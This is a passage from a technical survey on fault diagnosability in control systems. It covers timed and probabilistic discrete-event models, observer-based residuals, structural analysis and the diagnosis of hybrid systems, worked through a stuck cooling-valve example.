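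An engineer can include such losses in the model by splitting "open" into two events, one whose report reaches B and one whose report is lost. The ordinary diagnosability test then applies. The model must also limit the losses, because if the channel can lose every report, B has only its own sensor, and "dry" alone is not enough.

An observer can also fail altogether. *Robust codiagnosability of discrete event systems*, by Basilio and Lafortune, defines a version of co-diagnosability for observers that can fail and gives two tests for it, one based on diagnosers and one on verifiers. If any one observer may fail, then on every run at least two observers must each be able to detect the fault on its own.

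## What changes when timing and probability are modelled?

An observer who sees only the cooling valve's "flow" signal can't tell a stuck valve from a healthy one that hasn't signalled yet. If a healthy valve signals "flow" at least once every 60 seconds, an observer with a clock can tell them apart, because a longer gap means the valve is stuck. The observer then learns of the fault within 60 seconds, with one sensor and no access to the commands.

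Adding time to the model also makes delay bounds more meaningful. When every event is visible, the observer detects the stuck valve two events after the fault, but the untimed model doesn't limit how long those events take. Detection can take a week if the controller can leave the valve closed that long.

### Timed automata

A timed automaton is a finite automaton with clocks that all advance at the same rate. Conditions on the clocks determine when the automaton can make a transition and how long it can stay in a state, and a transition can reset clocks to zero.

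*Fault Diagnosis for Timed Automata* (Tripakis, 2002) extended the 1995 definition of diagnosability to timed automata. Projection still deletes the unobservable events but now keeps the time between the observable ones. A fault is $\Delta$-diagnosable if no healthy run has the same projection as a run in which at least $\Delta$ time units have passed since the fault.

Cassez illustrates this with a system that has an adjustable constant $\alpha$. After a visible event $a$, one of two things happens:

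- The system fails, which it can do only when more than $\alpha$ time units have passed since $a$. It then produces a visible event $b$ no later than 6 units after $a$.
- The system makes a harmless, unseen move and produces $b$ no later than 3 units after $a$.

An observer without a clock sees "$a$, $b$" whether or not the fault occurs, so it can never detect the fault. With a clock and $\alpha = 3$, the observer can detect it from the interval between the two events, because $b$ comes more than 3 units after $a$ exactly when the system has failed. The fault occurs after 3 units and $b$ comes by 6, so the observer never waits more than 3 units after the fault. A guarantee of 2 units is impossible, since the fault may occur at 3.1 and $b$ at 5.9, and until $b$ comes the observer can't rule out that the fault has yet to occur. An operator might reasonably act as soon as 3 units have passed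 without a $b$, since by then the fault has either happened or become inevitable.

With $\alpha = 2$, the two ranges overlap. The system can fail 2.5 units after $a$ and produce $b$ at 2.7, or make the harmless move at 2.5 and also produce $b$ at 2.7. No observable event follows, so the observer can never tell whether the fault occurred. A $b$ after more than 3 units still proves the fault, but the fault is not diagnosable because diagnosability requires detection on every faulty run.

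### Testing a timed model

Tripakis's test again uses a twin plant, in which each copy has its own clocks and time passes equally in both. The fault is undiagnosable exactly when the twin plant has a run on which the faulty copy fails and time then continues without limit. With $\alpha = 3$ there is no such run, because the faulty copy can produce $b$ only after 3 units and the healthy copy only up to 3, so they can never produce it together. With $\alpha = 2$, both copies can produce $b$ at 2.7, and time can then continue without limit.

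The condition that time continues without limit excludes "Zeno" runs, in which infinitely many events occur in a finite time, for example at times 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on. No real plant could produce such a run, so it should not count as evidence that a fault is undiagnosable. Tripakis also assumes that the model never reaches a state in which time can't advance.

Clocks take real values, so the twin plant has infinitely many states. Rajeev Alur and David Dill, who introduced timed automata, showed how to group clock values into finitely many regions. Values in the same region allow the same sequences of future events, so a search over regions can decide diagnosability using only polynomial memory.

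Cassez gives an argument that the problem is also PSPACE-hard. The construction adds two loops at a chosen state of any timed automaton, one labeled with the fault and one with a harmless unseen event. The fault is then undiagnosable exactly when the automaton can reach that state, and deciding whether it can is PSPACE-complete.

The number of regions is very large. By Cassez's formula, an automaton with $|L|$ states, $|X|$ clocks and a largest constant $K$ can have up to

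$$|L| \cdot |X|! \cdot 2^{|X|} \cdot K^{|X|}$$

regions. A model with five clocks and constants up to 60 gives a twin plant with ten clocks, which can have about $2 \times 10^{27}$ regions for each pair of states. Verification tools such as Kronos group the clock values more coarsely and build only the part of the graph they need. Once the test has shown that a fault is diagnosable, the engineer can find the smallest whole number $\Delta$ by binary search, with one extra clock to measure the time since the fault.

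Even much simpler timing makes the test hard. Zhang and Raisch (2021), in *Diagnosability of labeled max-plus automata*, study systems in which each transition takes a fixed time. Testing diagnosability is coNP-complete for these systems, so a polynomial-time test is unlikely to exist. To see why, suppose a healthy system gives a signal after exactly $N$ seconds. Before giving the signal, a faulty system passes through a series of unseen stages, and it can skip stage $i$ or spend $n_i$ seconds in it. The two can look alike only if some of the numbers $n_i$ add up to $N$, and deciding whether they do is the NP-complete subset-sum problem.

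### Why the diagnoser is harder to build

A finite automaton always has a finite diagnoser, though it may be exponentially large, but a timed automaton may not have one. Tripakis's diagnoser keeps a list of the states the system could be in, each with a set of possible clock values. After each observation, it computes every state the system could have reached through unobserved moves in exactly the time that has passed. The list can keep growing as the system runs, so the diagnoser may need unlimited memory. It also has to finish each update before the next event arrives. According to Zhang and Raisch, this online diagnosis takes doubly exponential time in the size of the model and of the observation record.

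The test avoids the problem because it compares only pairs of runs, as in the untimed case. Opacity cannot be checked this way, and Bollig proves that no algorithm can decide it for timed automata.

An engineer can instead look for a diagnoser that is a deterministic timed automaton, with fixed limits on its clocks and constants. Such a diagnoser runs fast and uses little memory, but it may not exist even if the fault is diagnosable. According to Zhang and Raisch, deciding whether one exists is 2EXPTIME-complete. The problem is only PSPACE-complete for event-recording automata, in which each clock measures the time since a particular event last occurred.

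A timed diagnoser may also have to react when no event arrives. If "flow" is the only event the observer can see, a stuck valve produces no further observations, so a program that runs only when an event arrives will never raise the alarm. Bollig notes that a real-time diagnoser may therefore need timeouts. Tripakis's program includes a timer that triggers an update when no event has arrived for a set period. If that period is 5 seconds, an alarm that relies on the absence of events can be up to 5 seconds late.

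### Certainty without a deadline

The 1995 definition treats a very unlikely run like any other. Suppose the observer of the cooling valve sees the commands and a thermometer that can signal "hot". Only a stuck valve causes this signal, with probability 0.1 in each cycle, independently of the other cycles. For any delay bound, the thermometer could stay silent for longer, and the observations would still fit a healthy run. The fault is therefore not diagnosable under the 1995 definition.

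In practice, the observer will almost certainly detect the stuck valve. The chance that it has given no signal after $n$ cycles is $0.9^n$, which falls below 1% at $n = 44$ and below one in a million at $n = 132$. The detection delay averages 10 cycles, with a standard deviation of about 9.5. *Diagnosability Degree of Stochastic Discrete Event Systems* shows that the mean and standard deviation of the delay are easy to compute in general for the diagnosable part of a system.

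Thorsley and Teneketzis (2005), in *Diagnosability of stochastic discrete-event systems*, introduced two weaker definitions for such cases, in which the model assigns a probability to each transition. The first, A-diagnosability, requires that the observer become certain of the fault with a probability that tends to one. Bertrand, Haddad and Lefaucheux (2014), in *Foundation of Diagnosis and Predictability in Probabilistic Systems*, write it for finite systems in a form that amounts to

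$$(\forall \varepsilon > 0)\,(\exists N)\,(\forall s \text{ faulty})\,(\forall n \ge N)\quad \Pr\big(\text{a healthy run still fits after } n \text{ more observations} \mid s\big) < \varepsilon.$$

The valve satisfies this definition. As in the 1995 definition, any alarm is certain to be correct, but the observer has no deadline for raising it. Bollig's system $S_4$ also had no deadline, but every faulty run was eventually detected. With the valve, some infinite faulty runs are never detected, but their total probability is zero.

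In a finite model, A-diagnosability depends on which transitions are possible, not on their probabilities. If a stuck valve caused "hot" in one cycle in a thousand, the fault would still be A-diagnosable, but the average wait would be 1,000 cycles. An engineer can therefore establish A-diagnosability without knowing the failure statistics, but needs them to estimate how long detection will take.

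When probability is modelled, an observer who can detect faults may also be unable to confirm that a system is healthy. Bollig showed that under a fixed delay bound, an observer who can do either can do both. With the thermometer, the observer will detect a stuck valve with probability one, but can never be certain that a healthy valve is healthy, because a stuck valve might have gone just as long without producing a reading that reveals the fault.

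### Confidence without certainty

Now suppose that healthy cycles also produce "hot", with probability 0.01. No sequence of signals can prove the fault any more, because a healthy valve could have produced it. The evidence still accumulates. Suppose that the valve either sticks at the start, with probability $p$, or never sticks. After $n$ cycles with $k$ signals, the odds that it has stuck are

$$\frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \left(\frac{0.1}{0.01}\right)^{k} \cdot \left(\frac{0.9}{0.99}\right)^{n-k} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot 10^{k} \cdot \left(\frac{10}{11}\right)^{n-k}.$$

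Each signal multiplies the odds of a fault by 10, and each quiet cycle reduces them by about 9%. If $p = 0.01$, the odds start at 99 to 1 against a fault. A stuck valve gives about 10 signals in 100 cycles, which moves the odds to about 19,000 to 1 in favour. A healthy valve gives about one signal in the same number of cycles, and the chance of a fault falls to about one in 120,000.

Thorsley and Teneketzis's second definition, AA-diagnosability, covers this case. Lefaucheux, in *Accurate Approximate Diagnosis of (Controllable) Stochastic Systems*, states it as a requirement that the probability of a fault, given the observations so far, tends to one on almost every faulty run. Equivalently, after a fault, the observer reaches any chosen confidence level below 100% with probability one.

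Unreliable sensors are a common reason to accept a confident diagnosis instead of a certain one. If a thermometer sometimes misses a "hot" event, diagnosis only takes longer, but if it sometimes reports "hot" by mistake, certainty becomes impossible. Thorsley, Yoo and Garcia's *Diagnosability of Stochastic Discrete-Event Systems Under Unreliable Observations* extends both definitions to sensors that miss or misclassify events, and describes such sensors as unavoidable in applications such as nuclear power.

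AA-diagnosability, as Lefaucheux states it, has a serious weakness because a fault can satisfy it even when the observer has no evidence from the sensors. Suppose the valve can stick in any cycle, with probability 0.001, and the observer sees only the commands, which carry no information about the valve. The chance that the valve is still healthy after $n$ cycles is $0.999^n$, which tends to zero. The observer's confidence in a fault therefore tends to one, and the fault is AA-diagnosable, even though the observer knows only the valve's age. After 4,603 cycles the observer would be 99% confident of a fault, even if the valve still worked. Before relying on the property, an engineer should check whether the confidence comes from the sensors or just from the passage of time.

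### Which guarantees are cheap to check

A-diagnosability is probably harder to test than the 1995 property. Bertrand and colleagues proved that the problem is PSPACE-complete and found an error in the polynomial test that Chen and Kumar had published in 2013. *Revised Test for Stochastic Diagnosability of Discrete-Event Systems* (2018) revised the 2013 algorithms and also proved that the problem is PSPACE-hard.

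A single endless faulty run that produces the same observations as a healthy run refutes the 1995 property. It doesn't refute A-diagnosability if its probability is zero, as with the stuck valve that never causes a "hot" signal. A test for A-diagnosability must therefore determine whether all the faulty runs that match healthy ones have a positive total probability. Different faulty runs can match different healthy runs, so the test must track every healthy explanation of the observations, much as a diagnoser does.

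One of Bertrand and colleagues' hardness proofs uses a system that produces random letters after a fault. The fault can stay hidden with positive probability exactly when, after some opening sequence, the healthy part of the system can produce every possible continuation. Checking this is at least as hard as deciding whether a finite automaton accepts every string, a standard PSPACE-complete problem. They also study two stricter properties that require the observer to resolve doubts about healthy runs as well, and deciding these is PSPACE-complete too. Diagnosers can need exponential memory. For one family of systems with $2n+2$ states, a diagnoser needs at least $2^n$ memory states.

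AA-diagnosability, the weaker property, turned out to be easier. Bertrand and colleagues left its complexity open in 2014, and *Accurate approximate diagnosability of stochastic systems* later settled it with a polynomial test. Lefaucheux explains that the test looks at pairs of states that the same observations can lead to. One state in the pair is faulty, and the other is a healthy state in a part of the system that can neither fail nor be left. For each pair, the test computes whether

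$$\max_E \big|\Pr\nolimits_{\text{faulty}}(E) - \Pr\nolimits_{\text{healthy}}(E)\big| = 1,$$

where $E$ ranges over sets of endless observation sequences. For the valve that sticks at the start or never, $E$ can be the set of sequences in which "hot" occurs in 10% of cycles in the long run. A stuck valve produces such a sequence with probability one and a healthy valve with probability zero. If every pair passes, the fault is AA-diagnosable. The number of pairs is at most quadratic in the number of states, and each check takes polynomial time.

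An operator would probably prefer to fix one acceptable error, such as 1%, and ask whether the observer will always reach 99% confidence after a fault. No algorithm can decide this in general, for any fixed error strictly between 0 and 1. Requiring the condition to hold for every positive error is equivalent to AA-diagnosability, which can be decided in polynomial time. AA-diagnosability is easier to decide because it depends only on whether the observer could distinguish faulty from fault-free behaviour in the long run, whereas the answer for a fixed error depends on the exact probabilities reached along each run. AA-diagnosability also becomes undecidable if the same waiting time must work for all faulty runs.

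| Guarantee after a fault | Cost of the test |
|---|---|
| Certainty within a fixed number of events (1995) | polynomial |
| Certainty within a fixed time, in a timed automaton | PSPACE-complete |
| Certainty with probability tending to one (A-diagnosability) | PSPACE-complete |
| A fixed level of confidence, such as 99% | undecidable |
| Every level of confidence below 100% (AA-diagnosability) | polynomial |
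| The same, with one waiting time for all faulty runs | undecidable |

Lefaucheux proves that if the controller can also disable events to help the diagnosis, deciding whether some control strategy achieves AA-diagnosability is EXPTIME-complete. When AA-diagnosability fails, computing the share of faulty runs that the observer will detect is PSPACE-complete.

Testing whether a fault can be predicted is easier than testing whether it can be detected. Bertrand and colleagues call a fault predictable if the observer can always tell beforehand that it will occur with probability one, and they show that testing this is NL-complete, like testing the 1995 property. Because few faults are predictable, they also define a mixed property, under which the observer may raise the alarm when the fault has either happened or become inevitable, as in Cassez's example after 3 time units without a $b$. Testing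 for this property is PSPACE-complete again.

### What an operator gives up

A-diagnosability does not guarantee detection by a fixed deadline. Suppose a stuck valve ruins the pipe after 20 cycles, and a thermometer that signals "hot" only for stuck valves has a 0.9 chance of missing the fault in each cycle. The signal will come too late in about 12% of cases, since $0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$. An A-diagnosable fault can therefore still be unsafe, so the operator needs to compare the distribution of the detection delay with the time available for repair.

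AA-diagnosability also means accepting false alarms. If the observer raises the alarm at 99% confidence and the model is right, at most one alarm in a hundred will be false. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but delays true ones, so choosing it means weighing unnecessary shutdowns against late ones.

The numbers also depend on assumptions that the 1995 definition does not require. The 44-cycle figure assumes that cycles are independent. If a stuck valve causes "hot" only in warm weather, the signal might still occur in 10% of cycles over a year, but 44 cycles without it on a cold night would be almost no evidence of whether the valve is stuck.

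## How are faults detected in systems with continuous dynamics?

A thermometer gives a numerical temperature rather than just a "hot" signal, and an engineer can use equations for the healthy plant to predict the reading. The difference between the actual reading and the prediction is called the residual. A residual near zero means that the measurements fit the healthy model, and if it grows, something has changed.

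### Observers and residuals

Engineers usually start with a linear model that holds near the plant's normal operating point. Esna Ashari and Feron (2018), in *Formally expressing the semantics of observer-based fault detection software*, use the form

$$\dot x = Ax + Bu + E_d d + E_f f, \qquad y = Cx.$$

The state $x$ contains quantities such as temperatures and pressures, $u$ contains the known inputs, and $y$ contains the measurements. The fault signal $f$ is zero while the plant has no fault, and $d$ stands for disturbances that should not cause an alarm.

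Simulating the healthy model is not enough to predict $y$, because nobody knows the exact starting state. A state observer runs the model alongside the plant and keeps correcting it with the measurements:

$$\dot{\hat x} = A\hat x + Bu + L(y - C\hat x), \qquad r = y - C\hat x.$$

Subtracting one model from the other gives the error $e = x - \hat x$:

$$\dot e = (A - LC)\,e + E_d d + E_f f, \qquad r = Ce.$$

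The input $u$ cancels out, so commands don't affect the residual. The engineer chooses the gain $L$ so that $A - LC$ is stable, which makes the error decay to zero if $d$ and $f$ are zero.

Suppose the cooling valve serves a vessel whose liquid is $x$ degrees warmer than the cooling water. With the valve open, $\dot x = -ax + u + d + f$, where $a = 0.1$ per minute. The disturbance is at most $\bar d = 0.05$ °C per minute and the thermometer is wrong by at most $\bar v = 0.1$ °C. Once the starting error has died away, the largest residual that a healthy vessel can produce is

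$$\tau = \frac{\bar d + (a + 2L)\,\bar v}{a + L}.$$

A threshold at $\tau$ rules out false alarms. A constant fault shifts the residual by $f/(a+L)$, but noise and disturbance can shift it the other way, so detection is certain only if $|f| > 2\,(\bar d + (a+L)\,\bar v)$. With $L = 0.4$, the threshold is 0.28 °C, and faults above 0.20 °C per minute are certain to be detected. With $L = 0.1$, the threshold rises to 0.40 °C, yet this detection limit falls to 0.14 °C per minute. Detection takes longer, though, because the error settles with a time constant of 5 minutes instead of 2.

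A valve that opens to only 80% of its normal flow removes less heat, which amounts to a fault of $f = 0.02x$. When the temperature is 20 °C above that of the cooling water, the fault is 0.4 °C per minute, and either observer detects it. At 5 °C above, the fault is 0.1 °C per minute, and both observers may miss it indefinitely.

Worst-case limits are often unknown or very loose, so many designers set the threshold from a false-alarm rate instead. In *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems*, Mohammadi, Krysander and colleagues (2025) assume a normally distributed residual with standard deviation $\hat\sigma$, so a 1% rate gives a threshold of about $2.58\,\hat\sigma$. The rate applies to each reading, so a monitor that takes one reading a second will give a false alarm every 100 seconds on average unless it filters the residual.

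### Which faults can be detected and told apart

A poorly chosen observer might miss a fault that a better one would catch. Varga (2019), in *Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, gives conditions that don't depend on the design. The measurements are a sum of the effects of inputs, disturbances, faults and noise $w$:

$$y = G_u u + G_d d + G_f f + G_w w.$$

Each $G$ is a matrix of transfer functions, which describe how a signal affects the measurements over time. Ignoring noise, a stable filter exists whose residual responds to fault $j$ but not to $u$ or $d$ exactly when

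$$\operatorname{rank}\,[\,G_d \;\; G_{f_j}] > \operatorname{rank}\, G_d.$$

If the condition fails, some disturbance could produce the same measurements as the fault. The condition holds, except in special cases, when there are more measurements than disturbances.

Noise doesn't change the condition, but it limits how small a fault the filter can detect. Varga estimates this limit as the size at which the fault's effect on the residual equals the largest effect of the noise. In the vessel with $L = 0.4$, this estimate is 0.14 °C per minute if the disturbance is counted as noise. Detection isn't guaranteed at that size because noise can also offset the fault's effect, so certain detection required 0.20 °C per minute.

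Deliberate interference may not show up in the residual at all. Li, Ding and colleagues (2026) note in *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* that attackers who know the model can falsify sensor and actuator signals in a way that evades the usual observers.

To find out which fault has occurred, the engineer builds several filters, each of which treats some of the faults as extra disturbances to ignore. A table of ones and zeros records which residual responds to which fault, and each fault's column is its signature. For filter $i$ the rank condition becomes

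$$\operatorname{rank}\,[\,G_d \;\; \hat G^{(i)} \;\; G_{f_j}] > \operatorname{rank}\,[\,G_d \;\; \hat G^{(i)}],$$

where $\hat G^{(i)}$ contains the columns of $G_f$ for the faults that the filter ignores. The condition must hold for every fault $j$ to which the filter should respond. The *Fault Detection and Isolation Tools (FDITOOLS) User's Guide* (2017) accordingly defines isolability relative to a chosen table.

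Suppose a system has three possible faults and no disturbances. Two measurements are normally enough to construct three residuals, each insensitive to a different fault. A single fault then triggers two of the residuals and is identified by the one it doesn't trigger. But any two faults together trigger all three residuals, so the pair can't be identified. Identifying every combination of faults requires a separate residual for each fault, sensitive only to that fault, which takes at least three measurements. In general, this property, called strong isolability, requires $\operatorname{rank}[G_d \; G_f] = \operatorname{rank} G_d + m_f$ for $m_f$ faults.

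One way to build such filters is the unknown-input observer, which adds a term $Hy$ to its estimate and chooses $H$ so that $(I - HC)E_d = 0$, which removes the disturbance from the error equation. This requires $\operatorname{rank}(CE_d) = \operatorname{rank}(E_d)$, and it must also be possible to stabilize the rest of the error. Esna Ashari and Feron tested three of these observers on a laboratory helicopter. The faults were a horizontal force, a small mass on one propeller and a heavy mass on the main arm. Each observer responded only to the fault it was designed for. A plain observer also partly separated the faults, but only after trial-and-error tuning.

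### Structural analysis

The rank conditions need a linear model with known coefficients. Early in a design, or for a large nonlinear plant, engineers may not have one. Structural analysis uses only a list of which variables appear in which equations. Frisk and Krysander (2017), in *Structural methods for analysis and design of large-scale diagnosis systems*, explain it with an electric motor:

$$\begin{aligned}
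&V = Ri + \ell\,\tfrac{di}{dt} + K i\omega, \qquad J\,\tfrac{d\omega}{dt} = T - b\omega, \qquad T_m = K i^2, \qquad T = T_m - T_l,\\
&y_i = i, \qquad y_\omega = \omega, \qquad y_T = T.
\end{aligned}$$

The voltage $V$ is known, and sensors measure the current $i$, the speed $\omega$ and the net torque $T$. The motor torque $T_m$ and load torque $T_l$ have no sensors. The electrical equation and the sensor equations for current and speed contain only two unknowns, $i$ and $\omega$. With three equations for two unknowns, one equation is left over as a check:

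$$r_1 = V - R\,y_i - \ell\,\dot y_i - K\,y_i\,y_\omega.$$

This residual responds to a change in the resistance $R$ or a fault in either sensor, but not to extra friction, because the residual doesn't use the equation that contains the friction coefficient $b$.

For large models, a graph algorithm called the Dulmage–Mendelsohn decomposition finds the overdetermined part, which has more equations than unknowns. A fault is structurally detectable if it enters an equation in this part. Fault $i$ is isolable from fault $j$ if the equation containing fault $i$ is still in the overdetermined part after deleting the equation containing fault $j$ (*Optimal Sensor Placement in Lithium-Ion Battery Pack for Fault Detection and Isolation*, 2020).

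Engineers then search for minimal testable sets, which have one equation more than unknowns and contain no smaller testable set. The motor has three:

| Residual and equations used | Resistance | Current sensor | Friction | Torque sensor | Speed sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $r_1$: electrical, $y_i$, $y_\omega$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $r_2$: mechanical, $y_\omega$, $y_T$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
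| $r_3$: electrical, mechanical, $y_i$, $y_T$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

These residuals can't distinguish a resistance fault from a current-sensor fault, or friction from a torque-sensor fault, because the faults in each pair have the same signature. A second current sensor would separate the first pair, and a second torque sensor would separate the other.

Residuals seldom cross their thresholds at the same moment. If the torque sensor fails and only $r_2$ has crossed so far, the pattern 0, 1, 0 matches no column in the table. Frisk and Krysander therefore advise against matching columns. A residual above its threshold is good evidence of one of the faults it responds to, but a residual below its threshold doesn't rule out any of them, because the fault may still be too small to detect. While only $r_2$ has crossed, the candidates are friction, the torque sensor and the speed sensor. When $r_3$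 also crosses, the speed sensor is ruled out, assuming there is only one fault.

Structural analysis gives best-case results, because the actual coefficients can cancel. Suppose two sensors measure $y_1 = x + f$ and $y_2 = 2x + 2f$. There are two equations and one unknown, $x$, so the fault $f$ is structurally detectable. But $f$ always looks like a change in $x$, so no residual can reveal it.

Fault Diagnosis Toolbox's *Use-case* applies the method to a car engine model with 94 equations, 90 unknowns and 11 faults. Every fault is structurally isolable from every other. The model has 4,496 minimal testable sets, but many require differentiating measured signals, as $r_1$ does for the motor, which amplifies noise. The developers kept 206 sets that avoid this, generated 728 candidate residuals from them and chose seven to separate four sensor faults.

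The seven residuals were run on measurements from a 12-minute highway driving cycle, with thresholds set for 1% false alarms. A fault in the air-flow sensor pushed three residuals over their thresholds. A fourth should also have responded, but the fault was too small compared with the noise. The program reliably detected a fault in the intake pressure sensor but sometimes confused it with the air-flow fault, although the two are structurally isolable.

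The same analysis can guide the design of models learned from data. Mohammadi and colleagues keep the structure of each testable set but replace its unknown functions with neural networks trained on healthy operation. They train several networks for each residual. If the networks' outputs differ too much, the conditions are probably unlike those in the training data, and the monitor does not report whether a fault is present.

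### Systems that switch between modes

A plant that changes how it operates needs more than one set of equations. *Fault Diagnosis and Prognosis Capabilities for Wind Turbine Hydraulic Pitch Systems* (2023) repeats the structural analysis for each operating region of the turbine. A model that also tracks the switches between regions must combine equations with events.

A hybrid automaton does this. It is an automaton in which each state, now called a mode, has its own equations. Bayoudh, Travé-Massuyès and Olive, in *Hybrid Systems Diagnosis by coupling Continuous and Discrete event Techniques*, define it by its continuous variables, modes, events, transitions, equations for each mode, and starting mode and values. A fault is an unobservable event that leads to a fault mode. In their version, mode $i$ has linear equations in sampled time:

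$$x(n+1) = A_i x(n) + B_i u(n), \qquad y(n) = C_i x(n) + D_i u(n).$$

To compare two modes, stack several consecutive measurements into one vector $Y$ and the inputs into $U$. In mode $i$, these satisfy $Y = O_i x + H_i U$, where $x$ is the unknown state at the start of the window and the matrices follow from $A_i$ to $D_i$. As with the test inputs for a partly stuck valve, $U$ is certain to separate modes $i$ and $j$ exactly when no measurements fit both, whatever the starting states:

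$$(H_i - H_j)\,U \notin \operatorname{range}\,[\,O_i \;\; O_j\,].$$

With no input, the left side is zero, which is always in the range, so the condition fails. This is one reason that *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Distinguishability of Linear Control Systems* (2011) describes the input's role as crucial. *Observability and Detectability of Linear Switching Systems* (2008) gives a computer-checkable condition for whether some input allows an observer to recover both the mode and the state. In the cooled vessel, if the liquid and the cooling water are at the same temperature and no heat enters, opening the valve does not change the thermometer reading.

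Bayoudh and colleagues obtain residuals for mode $i$ by choosing a matrix $\Omega_i$ with $\Omega_i O_i = 0$, which removes the unknown state:

$$\rho_i = \Omega_i\,(Y - H_i U).$$

Without noise, $\rho_i$ is zero whenever the system has been in mode $i$ for the whole window. The monitor computes the residuals of all modes at once and records a 0 for each zero residual and a 1 for each nonzero one. The resulting list is the signature of the current mode.

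The vessel needs two residuals, one from the equations with cooling flow and one from the equations without it. A healthy open valve has the signature (0, 1). A healthy closed valve has (1, 0), and so does a stuck valve, whether the latest command was "open" or "close". The temperature and the commands can distinguish a stuck valve from a healthy closed one only when used together.

### Turning signatures into events

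The method of Bayoudh and colleagues converts the hybrid system into a discrete-event one:

1. Compute the residuals and signature of every mode.
2. Compare the signatures at the two ends of each transition. If they differ, add an observable event after the transition to represent the change. If they are the same, the added event is unobservable.
3. Build an ordinary diagnoser from the enlarged automaton, which they call the behaviour automaton.

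For the vessel, a healthy cycle becomes "open, cooling starts, close, cooling stops", while a stuck valve gives only "open, close". The diagnoser detects the fault with certainty when "close" follows "open" with no signature change between them, so the thermometer serves in place of the flow sensor. The enlarged automaton is finite, so the twin-plant test also applies to it.

One worked example has four modes, two observable events $o_1$ and $o_2$, and three unobservable events. The residual signatures are (0,0,1,1,1,1) for mode 1 and (1,1,0,0,1,1) for mode 2. Modes 3 and 4 share the signature (1,1,1,1,0,0), so the residuals alone can't separate them. The events alone aren't enough either, because the diagnoser of the original automaton has a loop of uncertain states in which $o_1$ and $o_2$ alternate.

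In a 10-second simulation sampled every 0.01 seconds, the system moved from mode 1 to mode 2 after one second without an observable event. It then alternated between modes 4 and 3 as $o_2$ and $o_1$ occurred, and returned to mode 2, again without an observable event. The combined diagnoser tracked every mode change with a short delay. It detected the unobservable changes from changes in signature and used the observable events to distinguish modes 3 and 4.

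The simulation had no noise or disturbances. Modes 3 and 4 are ambiguous because each residual uses a window of only two consecutive samples. For the matrices in the paper, $CA$ and $CB$ are the same in both modes but $CA^2$ is not, so residuals over three samples would generally distinguish them. *Operating Modes Distinguishability Condition in Switching Systems* distinguishes between modes that differ in their inputs and outputs and modes that differ in their residuals. An engineer should try a longer window before concluding that two modes cannot be distinguished.

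Later work kept the method. *Diagnosability analysis of hybrid systems cast in a discrete-event framework* derives diagnosability conditions from the enlarged set of events and applies them to a spacecraft's attitude and orbit control. In *An Integrated Framework for Diagnosis and Prognosis of Hybrid Systems*, Chanthery and Ribot (2013) follow the same three steps and add an ageing law for each fault in each mode, so that the estimated mode also helps predict the next failure, but they give no numerical example. The software in *Applying Active Diagnosis to Space Systems by On-Board Control Procedures* (2019) also builds a behaviour automaton and plans discrete actions to resolve an ambiguous diagnosis.

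*Solving Diagnosability of Hybrid Systems via Abstraction and Discrete Event Techniques* keeps much less of the continuous model. Its abstraction records only which modes an observer can tell apart and which sets of modes the system can't stay in forever. Knowing the second can make a fault diagnosable. The stuck valve was undiagnosable when the controller could wait forever before issuing "open", but the controller can't do that if the vessel keeps warming and the valve must be opened at some temperature. The method starts with the coarsest abstraction, and if that is diagnosable, so is the hybrid system.

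### What the conversion loses

Just after a switch, the window of samples covers two modes and the residuals jump. Bayoudh and colleagues filter out these jumps by keeping each residual's 0 or 1 value until a new value has lasted for a set time. If the system stays in a mode for less than that time, no event is generated. They assume that signatures have time to settle between discrete events. A designer can space out commands to allow this time, but a fault can occur at any time, including just before a command.

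In the vessel, breaking the assumption causes false alarms. If the filter needs three minutes and the controller opens a healthy valve for only two, the diagnoser receives "open, close" with no change of signature and reports that the valve is stuck. The filter may also discard useful evidence. *On mode discernibility and switching detectability for linear switching systems* shows that residuals can reveal a switch between two modes even when the modes themselves can't be told apart.

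Slow drifts are hard to detect because the observer partly follows them. If the vessel's thermometer develops an offset $s$, an observer with gain $L$ corrects its estimate towards the wrong reading, and the residual settles at only $as/(a+L)$. With $L = 0.4$ this is a fifth of the offset. Without noise, the offset has to reach about 1.4 °C before the residual crosses the threshold of 0.28 °C. At 0.01 °C per minute this takes over two hours, during which no signature event occurs.

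After an alarm, identifying a discrete fault mode such as "sensor drifting" still leaves the drift rate unknown. *A More General Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* points out that a fully precise diagnosis would also have to include an estimate of this rate. The possible rates form a continuum, so there may be no smallest fault that explains the measurements, and a search for a minimal diagnosis may have no finite answer.

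Signatures also leave out the size of a fault. In exact arithmetic, a valve that opens to 80% has a different signature from a healthy one whenever the liquid is warmer than the cooling water, so the behaviour automaton contains an observable event for the fault. But when the liquid is only 5 °C warmer, the real residual may never cross its threshold, in which case the event never occurs. A proof of diagnosability on the behaviour automaton therefore covers only faults large enough to push every residual marked 1 in their signatures past its threshold. For smaller faults, a proof has to use the continuous states and outputs.

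## Can diagnosability be proved for continuous and hybrid systems?

Engineers can prove diagnosability exactly for some restricted classes of hybrid system, and up to a margin of error for many others, but no algorithm can decide it for all hybrid systems. The twin-plant test relies on the fact that, in a finite model, two runs that look alike must eventually repeat a pair of states. The temperature of a cooled vessel can take infinitely many values, so two runs can look alike forever without repeating a pair, and a search that lists the pairs may never end.

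No algorithm can decide diagnosability for every hybrid automaton. Reachability, the question of whether an automaton ever reaches a given mode, is already undecidable for hybrid automata in general. Cassez's two-loop construction for timed automata turns this question into one about diagnosability, so an algorithm that decided diagnosability for every hybrid automaton would also decide reachability.

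### Hybrid systems that reduce to finite ones

In *A Game-Theoretic approach to Fault Diagnosis of Hybrid Systems*, Bresolin and Capiluppi (2011) treat diagnosis as a game between an environment and a diagnoser. The environment chooses how the continuous variables evolve, which events occur, and whether and when the fault occurs. After each visible event, the diagnoser says whether a fault has occurred. It sees only the visible events and a measurement that sorts the visible variables into finitely many ranges. It wins if it reports a fault at some point after one occurs and never reports one on a run without a fault.

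An algorithm can solve the game if the states fall into finitely many groups and the system can do the same things from every state in a group. The groups then form a finite automaton, which has an ordinary diagnoser. Timed automata have this property. So do simple multirate automata, in which each variable changes at its own constant rate, and o-minimal automata, which allow much richer motion but reset their continuous variables at every jump, regardless of the old values. Bresolin and Capiluppi also list STORMED automata, whose flows and jumps move the state steadily in one direction. The cooled vessel fits none of these descriptions because its temperature follows an exponential curve, can rise and fall, and keeps its value at the moment the valve opens.

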